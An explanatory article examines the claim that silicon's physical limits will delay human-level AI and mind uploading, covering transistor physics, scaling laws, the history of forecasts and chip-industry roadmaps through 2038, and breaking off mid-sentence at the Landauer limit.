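# Silicon's physical limits and the timing of advanced AI and digital immortality

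## What is the argument that silicon sets a maximum on computing power?

Almost every computer in use today, from phones to the data centres that train AI systems, runs on tiny electrical switches made in silicon. For about half a century, engineers made those switches smaller every couple of years, and computers became faster and cheaper. The switches cannot keep shrinking forever, because silicon is made of atoms, which have a fixed size. Some physicists and futurists go further and argue that silicon computers have a maximum power and are close to it, so machines as intelligent as people, and human minds running as software, will not be possible until there is a different kind of computer.

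The argument has drawn attention because forecasts of advanced AI have long relied on hardware improvements. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence largely from the steady improvement of computers, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If that improvement stops early, such forecasts lose their main support.

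### Switches, chips and operations

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The physicist Michio Kaku, in a book excerpt published by Salon as *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (2011), compares it to a valve in a water pipe, since a small current controls whether a much larger one flows. If "on" stands for 1 and "off" for 0, a few transistors wired together can compare two digits or add them. The standard design for such circuits, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), pairs transistors of two opposite kinds. One blocks the current whenever the other passes it, so the pair uses little power except when switching.

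A chip is a piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors and wires. Factories print the circuit by shining light through patterned masks onto a silicon wafer and using gases to add material or etch it away, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *The End of Moore's Law*. Printing a circuit with a million components takes about as long as printing one with ten, so manufacturers have a strong reason to fit in more. A modern AI chip holds tens or hundreds of billions of transistors.

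AI programs spend most of their time multiplying and adding. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such step on numbers that may have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of steps a machine completes per second. Chips can store these numbers in different formats. FP16 uses 16 bits (sixteen 0s and 1s) per number, which allows 65,536 different patterns, while FP8 allows 256 and FP4 only 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but their circuits are smaller and use less energy, so a chip designed for FP4 can do far more operations per second in that format than in FP16. FLOP/s figures for two chips are therefore comparable only if they use the same format.

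Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, would mean modeling a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. Digital immortality is the hoped-for result: a person's mind continues as software after the body dies. Kaku (2021), in *As the golden age of silicon comes to an end*, uses the phrase more loosely, for a program that plays back video answers the actor William Shatner recorded over four days. Looking up video clips takes hardly any computing power, so silicon's limits matter only for digital immortality through mind uploading.

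### The argument in four steps

1. Transistors cannot shrink below a certain physical size.
2. Silicon computers therefore have a maximum processing power.
3. Advanced AI and mind uploading need more processing power than that.
4. Both must therefore wait for a new substrate, meaning a different physical material and type of device to compute with.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. Brooks explains it with piles of sand. Suppose a pile on the table means "yes" and no pile means "no". Half the sand would carry the same message, and so would half of that, which is why engineers could keep shrinking transistors without changing what the circuits did. Eventually the pile is a single grain and can't be halved again. McKenzie (2023) recounts in *Physics World* that Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, regarded the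 speed of light and the finite size of atoms as limits engineers would never get around.

The third step has long had opponents. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

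"Processing power" can mean at least five different quantities, and a limit on one need not limit the others. The mistake in the second step is to treat it as a single quantity, like the strength of an I-beam or the volume of a bottle.

### Five meanings of "processing power"

- the number of transistors on a chip
- the speed of a single processor
- operations per joule of energy
- operations per dollar
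- the total computing power in the world

Moore's law is the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By Brooks's count, Moore's original 1965 article rested on only four real data points, which were chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965. Moore extrapolated a doubling every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and by McKenzie's count the processors of 2023 had more than 10 billion. That is about 22 doublings in 52 years, or one every two years and four months.

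For most of that time, a chip with more transistors was also faster because of Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant as transistors shrink. It is named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Suppose an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of 2, so the energy falls by a factor of about 2.8. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses half as much power as before. The chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors, run them 40% faster, and give off the same amount of heat.

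In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, so running a chip faster made it hotter. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, computing power had grown more than a thousandfold over the preceding two decades and has grown much more slowly since. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising for years after processor speed had nearly stalled, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

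Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is about the third quantity. It is the observation that computations per joule double at a regular interval, which was about a year and a half for most of the history of electronic computers. Smaller transistors contributed a great deal to this, but designers can also save energy by using a shorter number format or building a circuit for one kind of task. For example, designers optimised graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, for multiplying large grids of numbers. Soft Machines attributes only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, to Moore's law. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic.

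The cost of computation can also change independently of the number of transistors on a chip. McKenzie puts the price of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's newest factory at $33 billion, compared with $15 to $20 billion for plants built a few years earlier. If factory costs rise fast enough, new chips can hold more transistors without giving buyers more computation per dollar. Computation can also get cheaper without a new chip design, because the price of an existing one can fall once its maker has paid off the factory. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed redefining Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because engineers might find ways to increase computing power without making transistors smaller.

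The world's total computing power depends on how many chips people buy as well as on how good each one is. Even if transistors never improved again, that would put no direct limit on the number of chips in a data centre. Soft Machines argues that this is unlikely to help much, because buying more chips adds computing power linearly while demand from AI grows exponentially. This is a serious objection, but it concerns money and electricity and has little to do with the physical limit on transistor size.

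Kaku blurs different meanings of computing power. In Salon he defines Moore's law as a doubling of "computer power" every eighteen months, then dates its end by when transistors will reach the size of atoms. A minimum transistor size limits the number of transistors on a flat chip of a given area. It would delay AI only if it also limited how much computation a laboratory can afford to run, and showing that requires further premises about prices, energy and the wiring between chips. Even a limit on speed might only make a machine mind slower. Vinge mentions that a human-equivalent machine might run on weaker hardware at a fraction of human speed, though he considered this far-fetched.

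### Where the argument came from

The idea that intelligence requires a certain amount of hardware is older than the worry about silicon. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the disappointments of AI on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He saw no limit coming and expected engineers to close the gap in about ten years, partly by linking many small processors, an approach that relies on the fifth quantity.

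In 1993, Vinge described what might happen if computer hardware reached a limit. Performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". This is close to the modern argument but does not depend on the physics of silicon. In Vinge's scenario, hardware reached a limit because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and that limit prevented machine intelligence only if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed.

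Kaku made the physical argument in *Technological Notes*, a late-1990s article in The Independent that responded to AI researchers who expected robots to surpass human intelligence by 2050. Kaku agreed that Moore's law, if it continued, would bring chips level with the brain by about then, but wrote that it would collapse long before, because by 2020 transistors would approach the size of coils of DNA and silicon is not stable at that scale. Every replacement was speculative, so "all bets are off after 2020". This is one of the earliest clear statements that silicon's limit undermines a predicted date for machine intelligence. It is milder than the four-step version, since Kaku concluded that the date was unknowable and left open the possibility that quantum computers would take over from silicon.

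*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) contains the full chain of the argument, including the hope of immortality. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped design three families of microprocessor. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, and he was not certain that a successor would arrive in time. Then he learned of progress in molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace transistors, and came to think that by 2030 people could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough to realise the "dreams" of Moravec and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who foresaw people gaining near immortality by merging with machines. Joy found this alarming, but his reasoning follows the same argument, in which a new substrate makes the dreams possible.

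Paul Almond (2006) raised the problem specifically for mind uploading. Chip-makers print smaller features by using light of shorter wavelength, and Almond pointed out that they would eventually need X-rays, which nobody had a workable way to focus. He expected new kinds of computer to take over then, perhaps with faster progress than before. The machines that print today's most advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), close to the X-ray range, and focus it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

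The argument has not gone away. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers put forward a version about AI chips in 2025.

### Kaku's forecast of 2012

The best-known version of the argument dates from the end of April 2012. The Register's *Moore's Law has ten years to run, predicts physicist* quoted Kaku as expecting "the collapse of Moore's Law" in about ten years, and reported his view that overheating and leaking current would make silicon transistors of five nanometres and below useless. *Famous Physicist Predicts the End of Silicon-Based Computing* (Gelber, 2012) adds that he expected three-dimensional chips to come next, followed by molecular computers and then quantum computers around the end of the century. In a 2010 interview with Big Think, Kaku had already cited the coming breakdown of Moore's law as the reason to distrust predictions that machines will match people by a date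 such as 2029.

Taken literally, the forecast failed, since TSMC's "5 nm" process was in use by 2020 and "2 nm" followed in 2025. But process names are marketing terms that have not corresponded to physical dimensions for years. McKenzie notes that in a "2 nm" chip, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next is nearer 50 nm. Kaku may not have meant five nanometres either. That figure comes from the reporter's paraphrase, while in both the 2011 excerpt and the 2021 interview Kaku speaks of a layer five *atoms* across. Ten silicon atoms span roughly 2 nm, so five would span about 1 nm, and the sale of "5 nm" chips does not test that claim.

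Transistor density is a fairer test of Kaku's prediction, and by that measure he did rather well. Soft Machines estimates the smallest possible footprint of a transistor in each generation since 1994. By its figures, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002. Growth then slowed slightly up to 2009, and held up for another decade after manufacturers stood the transistor's channel on edge like a fin. Since 2020 it has slowed markedly. Under the industry's 2023 roadmap, density is expected to double once more around 2031, when manufacturers stack two transistors on top of each other, with no further shrinking after that. The slowdown came within a couple of years of Kaku's date, but whether it counts as a "collapse" is debatable, since McKenzie, looking at much the same technology in 2023, judged that Moore's law was not yet finished.

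Kaku had warned repeatedly that Silicon Valley could turn into a rust belt, because nobody would buy a new computer that was no better than the old one. Instead, the H100 was made on a "5 nm" production line, demand for AI chips soared, and large language models were built with computing power that kept rising by other means. Kaku repeated the warning in 2021, when he still placed the five-atom layer "in the coming years".

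### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted almost the same end date for silicon as Kaku. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, but he denied that this would stop the growth of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, and found that the growth began long before the chip. It ran through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The growth also sped up, from doubling every three years before 1950 to doubling about every year by the end of the century.

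On this account, each technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. As one curve flattens, researchers and money move to the next technology, and the successive S-curves together form an exponential. Moore's law was the fifth curve in the series. The sixth technology would build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, and would take over during the 2010s.

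An earlier paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), gives a similar account but pays more attention to how engineers overcame apparent limits. It traces how the moving parts of calculating machines shrank from gears to relay contacts to electrons, then describes two earlier panics about the limits of chips. In the mid-1970s, when features were near 3 micrometres, experienced engineers argued that the wavelength of light, stray impurity atoms, heat and interference between wires would soon halt progress. Research laboratories already had solutions to all of these problems, and funding to develop them came once the need was acute. Similar warnings followed in 1996 about features of 0.1 micrometres. This history gives some reason to doubt new predictions of when progress will end.

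| When | Who | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| mid-1970s | engineers, as Moravec reports | soon |
| 1996 | press articles, as Moravec reports | about 2006 |
| 1998 | Bostrom, for the silicon technology of the time | about 2007 |
| until 1999 | Joy | about 2010 |
| late 1990s | Kaku in The Independent | by 2020 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | by 2019 |
| 2012 | Kaku in The Register | about 2022 |

The failed predictions of when silicon would reach its limit show that people underestimated it. They are weaker evidence for Kurzweil's law, because since the 1970s computing has passed each predicted limit through better silicon, not a successor to it. In 1976 Moravec anticipated superconducting switches, in 2000 Joy anticipated molecular electronics, and Kurzweil anticipated nanotubes, but none of these has displaced the silicon transistor. Four past replacements of one computing technology by another are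 also a small sample from which to infer that the fifth will come on time.

Kurzweil's choice of measure partly defends him. He tracked speed per dollar so that better design would count as well as smaller parts, and his list of possible successors included three-dimensional silicon chips, which is roughly where the industry's roadmap now leads. Kaku looked at how few atoms wide a chip's parts could get. Both were right, to a fair extent, about what they measured. Growth in transistor density slowed about when both men expected, and computing power kept growing without a new substrate, which neither had predicted.

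Silicon's long success may have delayed its replacement. Soft Machines argues that CMOS crowded out other approaches, some of which might have had advantages. Brooks gives examples from computer design, including the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two unconventional computers that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory. Ordinary processors, whose performance kept doubling on schedule, overtook both before they could become established. A rival to the silicon transistor now has more time to catch up than those machines had.

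## What stops silicon transistors from shrinking further?

Several limits stop silicon transistors from shrinking further, and most take effect while the parts are still dozens of atoms across. Between 2012 and 2019, Intel cut the distance between neighboring transistor gates from 90 nm to 54 nm. In its current manufacturing process, the distance is still 50 nm, according to Intel (2026). The slowdown follows from how a transistor works as a switch.

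### How a field-effect transistor switches

CMOS circuits use field-effect transistors. Current enters at one end, the source, and leaves at the other, the drain. A short stretch of silicon called the channel connects them. The gate is a metal electrode next to the channel, separated from the silicon by a very thin layer of insulator.

In one of the two kinds of transistor, manufacturers add phosphorus or arsenic atoms to the source and drain, and each added atom supplies an electron that can move freely. An electron needs extra energy to get from the source into the channel. With no voltage on the gate, this energy barrier is high and hardly any electrons cross it. A positive gate voltage attracts electrons and lowers the barrier, so they flow through the channel to the drain, where the supply voltage gives them a lower energy. The gate voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct well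 is its threshold voltage. The other kind of transistor works the same way with the voltages reversed.

A good switch has to carry a large current when on and very little when off, and change quickly between the two (*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). For decades, until the early 2000s, engineers could concentrate on speed because the off current was too small to matter.

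### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still leaks. Heat keeps the electrons in the source moving at random, and a few always have enough energy to cross the barrier. The fraction that can cross falls exponentially with the barrier's height E:

fraction ≈ e^(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. Below the threshold, then, raising the gate voltage by V multiplies the current by at most e^(qV/kT). For a tenfold change in current, the voltage has to change by

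V = (kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV

at 300 kelvin, or about 27°C. Real transistors need roughly 65 to 100 mV, because some of the gate's voltage does not reach the barrier. At 85°C, a normal temperature inside a busy processor, even a perfect transistor needs 71 mV.

Nothing in this derivation depends on silicon. A channel made of another material has the same limit if its electrons also have to climb over a barrier that a gate raises and lowers.

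This limit of 60 mV for each tenfold drop in current determines how well a low-voltage transistor can turn off. Lowering the gate voltage from threshold to zero cuts the current by a factor of 100,000 if the threshold is 0.3 V, but only by a factor of about 316 if it is 0.15 V.

An example chip gives off 100 watts, 99 from switching and 1 from leakage. Its supply voltage is 1.2 V and its threshold voltage is 0.3 V. Halving every dimension of its transistors lets four times as many fit in the same area. The table compares three ways to then set the voltage and the clock speed (the rate at which the chip performs its basic steps).

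| | Original | Voltages halved, clock doubled | Voltages kept, clock doubled | Voltages and clock kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1.2 V | 0.6 V | 1.2 V | 1.2 V |
| Threshold voltage | 0.3 V | 0.15 V | 0.3 V | 0.3 V |
| Switching power | 99 W | 99 W | 396 W | 198 W |
| Leakage power | 1 W | 632 W | 4 W | 4 W |
| Total | 100 W | 731 W | 400 W | 202 W |

In the second column, which follows Dennard's rule, switching power stays at 99 watts as predicted, but each transistor leaks 316 times as much current. With four times as many transistors at half the voltage, leakage power rises 632-fold. Dennard's rule ignores leakage, a reasonable simplification when threshold voltages were high enough to make leakage negligible.

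Keeping the voltages the same as transistors shrink avoids the leakage but makes the chip hotter, even at the same clock speed. Lowering only the supply voltage doesn't help much either, because the current through a transistor that is on depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. As the two get close, the transistor becomes slow.

Manufacturers settled for something close to the last column and saved power in other ways, such as switching off idle parts of the chip. Supply voltages fell from 5 V around 1990 to about 1.2 V in the mid-2000s, but only to around 0.7 V over the next twenty years. The clock speed of Intel's Pentium processors rose 38-fold, from 100 MHz in 1994 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

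### What goes wrong in a short channel

A separate set of problems appears when the channel itself gets short.

The drain's electric field also lowers the barrier. In a long channel it affects only the far end, but in a short one it reaches the source, and the transistor leaks even when the gate is off. Engineers estimate how far the drain's influence extends with a length called λ:

λ = √[(ε_Si / (N × ε_ox)) × t_Si × t_ox]

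Here t_Si is the thickness of the silicon channel, t_ox is the thickness of the insulator, and N is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. ε_Si and ε_ox are the electrical permittivities of silicon and of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, and the ratio ε_Si/ε_ox is about 3. As a rule of thumb, the gate has to be at least five or six times as long as λ. For a channel 5 nm thick and an insulator 1 nm thick, the minimum gate length is 19 to 23 nm if the gate covers one side of the channel, and 10 to 12 nm if it covers all four.

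Chip engineers arrived at a similar number in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast they prepare through the IEEE, a professional society. According to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, an early IRDS white paper expected channel length to level off at around 12 nm because shorter channels would be too hard to turn off. Researchers can go lower in a laboratory, and Intel has made a transistor with a 6 nm gate, according to Lammers in *Semiconductor Digest*. By the formula above, a gate that short needs a channel less than 2 nm thick, which is fewer than ten atoms. Electrons in a layer that thin keep scattering off its surfaces, which slows them down.

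**Tunnelling.** Electrons can also pass through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, because they behave as waves. This quantum effect first became a practical problem in the gate insulator, which by the early 2000s was about 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide. Leakage rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner (Vogler, 2011). The solution was hafnium oxide, which has about five times the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so a 3 nm layer gives the gate as much influence over the channel as 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide would. Intel began selling chips with hafnium-based insulators in 2007.

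Tunnelling straight from source to drain is harder to avoid. For a simple rectangular barrier of height φ and length L, the probability that an electron gets through is roughly

e^(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ)

where m is the electron's effective mass in silicon and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass 0.19 times that of a free electron, removing one nanometre from the barrier makes tunnelling about 12 times as likely. At 12 nm, tunnelling is some fifty million times rarer than crossing the same barrier by heat. The two are equal at a little under 5 nm, and at 3 nm tunnelling is about 70 times as common. Real barriers are rounded, so these figures are only approximate.

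This gives some support to the five-nanometre limit that The Register attributed to Kaku, if that limit refers to the real length of the gate. But manufacturers have stopped shortening gates at more than twice that length, mostly because of the drain's influence and the lack of space for other parts.

**Variation.** A channel 12 nm long, 20 nm wide and 5 nm thick contains about 60,000 silicon atoms. Manufacturers used to tune the threshold voltage by adding impurity atoms to the channel. At a typical concentration of one per 1,000 cubic nanometres, this channel would contain an average of 1.2 impurity atoms. About 30% of such transistors would have none and 12% would have three or more, so their thresholds would differ widely. Modern designs mostly leave these impurities out of the channel and set the threshold with the gate materials.

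Transistors still vary in size. If this variation follows a bell curve, a chip with 100 billion transistors has about a hundred that are more than six standard deviations smaller than average, and the circuit has to tolerate or replace them.

**Space.** Gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is the sum of the gate length, the width of one metal contact and the widths of two insulating spacers, according to SemiWiki. A 48 nm pitch might consist of a 15 nm gate, a 19 nm contact and two 7 nm spacers. There is little room left to shrink any of these parts. A narrower contact has more resistance. A thinner spacer increases the capacitance between gate and contact, so each switch takes more energy.

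### Wires, heat and the cost of printing

The transistors on a chip connect through a dozen or more layers of metal wire. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so halving both its width and height quadruples its resistance per unit of length. Narrow copper wires have even higher resistance than this predicts, because electrons in copper travel about 40 nm between collisions, and in a wire narrower than that they hit the walls first. Copper also needs a lining about 2 nm thick to keep it from seeping into the surrounding insulator, which leaves less room for the copper itself.

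*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap* puts the closest wire spacing in today's "2 nm" chips at 22 nm, which makes each wire about 11 nm wide and leaves 7 nm for copper inside the lining. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops new chip technology with most of the large manufacturers, projects a spacing of 12 to 16 nm for 2038. A wire 7 nm wide would have room for only 3 nm of copper. One alternative is ruthenium, which can work with little or no lining. Intel has tested ruthenium wires with air gaps between them and reduced capacitance by up to about 35% compared with copper.

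Heat constrains the whole chip. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, most of it in 8.1 square centimetres of silicon. That is roughly ten times as much heat per unit of area as a kitchen hotplate produces. Because voltages no longer fall much with transistor size, packing transistors more tightly concentrates the heat further.

Shrinking transistors no longer automatically makes circuits faster. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, researchers simulated a ring of 15 inverters with dimensions planned for the early 2030s. An inverter is the simplest CMOS circuit and turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. After further reductions in unwanted capacitance, the ring ran about as fast as one built from today's transistors. For the following generations, the researchers aimed only to keep the speed steady within a limit on heat.

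Printing costs can stop a manufacturer from shrinking transistors well before physical limits do. In one exposure, a printing machine can make features as small as about 0.32 × wavelength / NA, where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Standard machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33, so they can print lines about 13 nm wide that repeat every 26 nm. Wires that repeat every 22 nm therefore need more than one exposure per layer, and each extra exposure adds cost and opportunities for error.

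ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, now sells one with an NA of 0.55, which can print 8 nm lines. It weighs 165 tons and costs $380 million, according to Cutress's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026). It prints only half as much area per exposure as the older machines, so a large AI chip has to be stitched together from two exposures or redesigned in smaller pieces. TSMC, the largest manufacturer, does not think the new machine is worth it yet. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that even the processes TSMC plans for 2029 will not use it.

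### How engineers have redesigned the transistor

Until about 2011, a transistor's channel lay flat in the surface of the chip, with the gate on top. Intel then introduced channels that stand up like fins, and the rest of the industry followed over the next few years. The gate covers three sides of a fin, so it can turn off a shorter channel. A fin also carries more current for the area it takes up.

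Fins reached their limit mainly because manufacturers can't carve them out of silicon at a uniform width. Lammers quotes Victor Moroz of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, as saying that the width varies with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm. A fin may collapse below 3.5 nm, so Moroz says designers can't aim for a width below about 5.5 nm.

**Gate-all-around nanosheets**, the current design, replace the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, with the gate surrounding each sheet on all four sides. This lowers the short-channel limit again. It also reduces variation, because manufacturers grow the sheets layer by layer instead of carving them. Moroz puts the standard deviation of their thickness at less than 0.2 nm, about the size of an atom.

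One way to bring neighbouring transistors closer is the forksheet, in which an insulating wall touches one side of the sheets. The gate then covers only three sides of each sheet instead of four. According to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, chipmakers worry that this gate will not turn off short channels properly. In a later version, imec moved the wall to improve performance and simplify manufacturing.

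**Stacked complementary transistors.** Every CMOS circuit needs both n-type and p-type transistors, which today sit side by side with a gap between them. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one sits on top of the other. This removes the gap and saves much of the second transistor's area. Intel's experiments suggest that logic circuits would shrink by 30% to 50%, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap*. Stacking saves space but doesn't shorten the gate, so the limits inside the channel remain. It also makes heat worse, because two transistors give off heat in the area of one.

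The lower transistor is also hard to reach with a wire. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new way to connect to it from the back of the wafer. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45% to 85%, and they carried five times as much current as before. But a product with billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work.

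Chips have traditionally received power from the same side as their signals, through 15 or more layers of wiring. Manufacturers can ease the limit on wiring by thinning the wafer and putting the power wires on its back, which shortens the power's path and leaves more room for signals on the front. Intel already sells such chips and measured 11% less area for a wired circuit, along with either up to 6% higher clock speed or more than 15% less switching power.

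**Stacked chips.** Manufacturers can also stack finished chips or put several side by side in one package, so that signals travel a shorter distance than they would across a circuit board. TSMC (2026) plans to offer packages with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory in 2028, and in 2029 to stack chips made with its most advanced process. These methods improve wiring and total area but don't shrink the transistors. Cooling is again difficult, because heat from one chip may have to pass through another.

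### Why "2 nm" is not a length

Process names such as "2 nm" label generations, or "nodes", of manufacturing technology, and they once referred to a real dimension. According to EDACafe (2020), which draws on the IRDS, roadmaps from 1992 named nodes after half the spacing of the tightest metal wires, which was about the length of a gate. During the 1990s, marketing pressure led companies to choose smaller numbers, and the names gradually stopped matching the measurements.

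The gates in today's leading chips are 12 to 18 nm long, but companies' own descriptions can mislead readers about size. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes transistor nodes "just 0.7 nanometers, or 7 angstroms, wide" and compares them with a red blood cell. A part 0.7 nm wide would be three or four silicon atoms across. The article later explains that 7 angstroms is not the width of the chip's contacted metal wires, though it would have been many generations ago.

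Gate pitch and standard cell height are more useful measures. A standard cell is a small block of transistors from which designers build circuits. Multiplying the pitch by the height gives a rough measure of how much area a circuit needs. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the figures below, which come from imec's May 2026 roadmap. "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so "A14" means "1.4 nm".

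| Node name | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

By imec's dimensions, transistor density rises by a factor of 3.25 from "2 nm" to "0.3 nm" in about 12 years, which is one doubling every seven years. If the node names were actual lengths, the factor would be 44. A smaller gate pitch contributes a factor of only 1.23, and shorter cells contribute the rest. From A7 onwards, imec expects manufacturers to shorten cells by stacking transistors.

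The 2022 edition of the IRDS projected nearly the same fall in gate pitch, from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. Several new versions have followed, and the newest listed on IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* is a 2025 update. Imec is more optimistic about density than the 2023 update that Soft Machines used, which projected only one more doubling. Imec's dates are best read as targets, because its business is developing these technologies.

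IEEE (2016) forecast that the basic dimensions of chips would stop shrinking around 2024, which has held up fairly well. Tom's Hardware puts the gate pitch of TSMC's "3 nm" process, which entered production before 2024, at 45 nm, slightly less than imec's figure for the later "2 nm" generation. Cell height, by contrast, kept falling. Memory has shrunk less than logic. SemiWiki judged that SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, had virtually stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes.

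### The state of manufacturing at the end of 2026

TSMC has made "2 nm" chips in volume since the last quarter of 2025, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *台積電 1.4 奈米製程將如期於 2028 年量產* (2026). These are its first chips with nanosheet transistors. Its A16 process, which also supplies power from the back of the chip, has been delayed from 2026 to 2027.

TSMC plans to begin trial production of its next process, A14, in 2027 (Chen, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*, 2026). Outside estimates for the start of volume production range from the first half of 2028 (DIGITIMES, *預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上*, 2026) to late 2028 (Tom's Hardware). TSMC intends to follow A14 in 2029 with A12, which delivers power from the back of the chip, and A13, which reduces area by 6%.

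These steps are small by past standards. In 2011, according to Vogler, an imec executive told an industry conference that continuing Moore's law required cutting area by 50% every two to three years. By imec's current figures, the step from N2 to A14 cuts area by 18%. New processes also take longer to develop. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says it now often takes five to seven years to get from the first research to high-volume production.

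Intel's 18A process brought nanosheets and back-side power to market together in 2025. An improved version, in trial production by June 2026, offers 9% more speed at the same power, or 18% less power at the same speed, with no change in gate pitch. Intel has moved volume production of its next process, 14A, forward from 2029 to 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028*.

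Intel is also the first to use ASML's new printing machine to make products for sale, though only for some layers of some laptop processors. ASML (2026) says the machines have processed more than a million wafers at Intel, including wafers used for testing and research. For the longer term, Intel has built stacked inverters with a gate pitch of 45 nm, and Lammers reports that TSMC has built one at 48 nm.

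In June 2026, IBM announced what it called "the world's first sub-1 nanometer chip technology". The design, NanoStack, also stacks transistors. IBM builds the two layers on separate wafers and bonds them together, with the upper transistors offset from the lower ones, so engineers can choose different materials for each layer. According to IBM (2026), a fingernail-sized chip would hold nearly 100 billion transistors, almost twice as many as the "2 nm" chip it presented in 2021. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than that chip.

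The evidence so far consists of parts, including a working inverter and memory cells that scale by 40%. These results show that the structure can compute, but provide little evidence about whether a factory could make 100 billion of these transistors at an acceptable cost. IBM Research estimates that an AI chip made this way could perform six times as many operations per second as today's popular ones. Twice as many transistors running 50% faster would give a factor of three. Some of the remaining gain may come from the comparison with today's AI chips, which use older processes than "2 nm".

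IBM sold its chip factories in 2015, so it will probably need another company to manufacture NanoStack in volume. IBM thinks production could begin in five years at the earliest, which would be 2031. Imec expects stacked transistors around 2033, while an older SemiWiki analysis predicted them for about 2029.

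## How much computing could silicon deliver per unit of energy?

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4×10¹² FP16 operations per joule. The most detailed published estimate is that silicon chips could eventually do about 200 times better, give or take a factor of five. Energy matters because a data centre that is already using all of its fixed electricity supply can do more computation only if each operation takes less energy.

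### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release at least kT of heat (Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature). Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected this in the early 1960s. As Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, explain, only operations that destroy information have to release heat. The minimum for each bit is the Landauer limit, which at room temperature is

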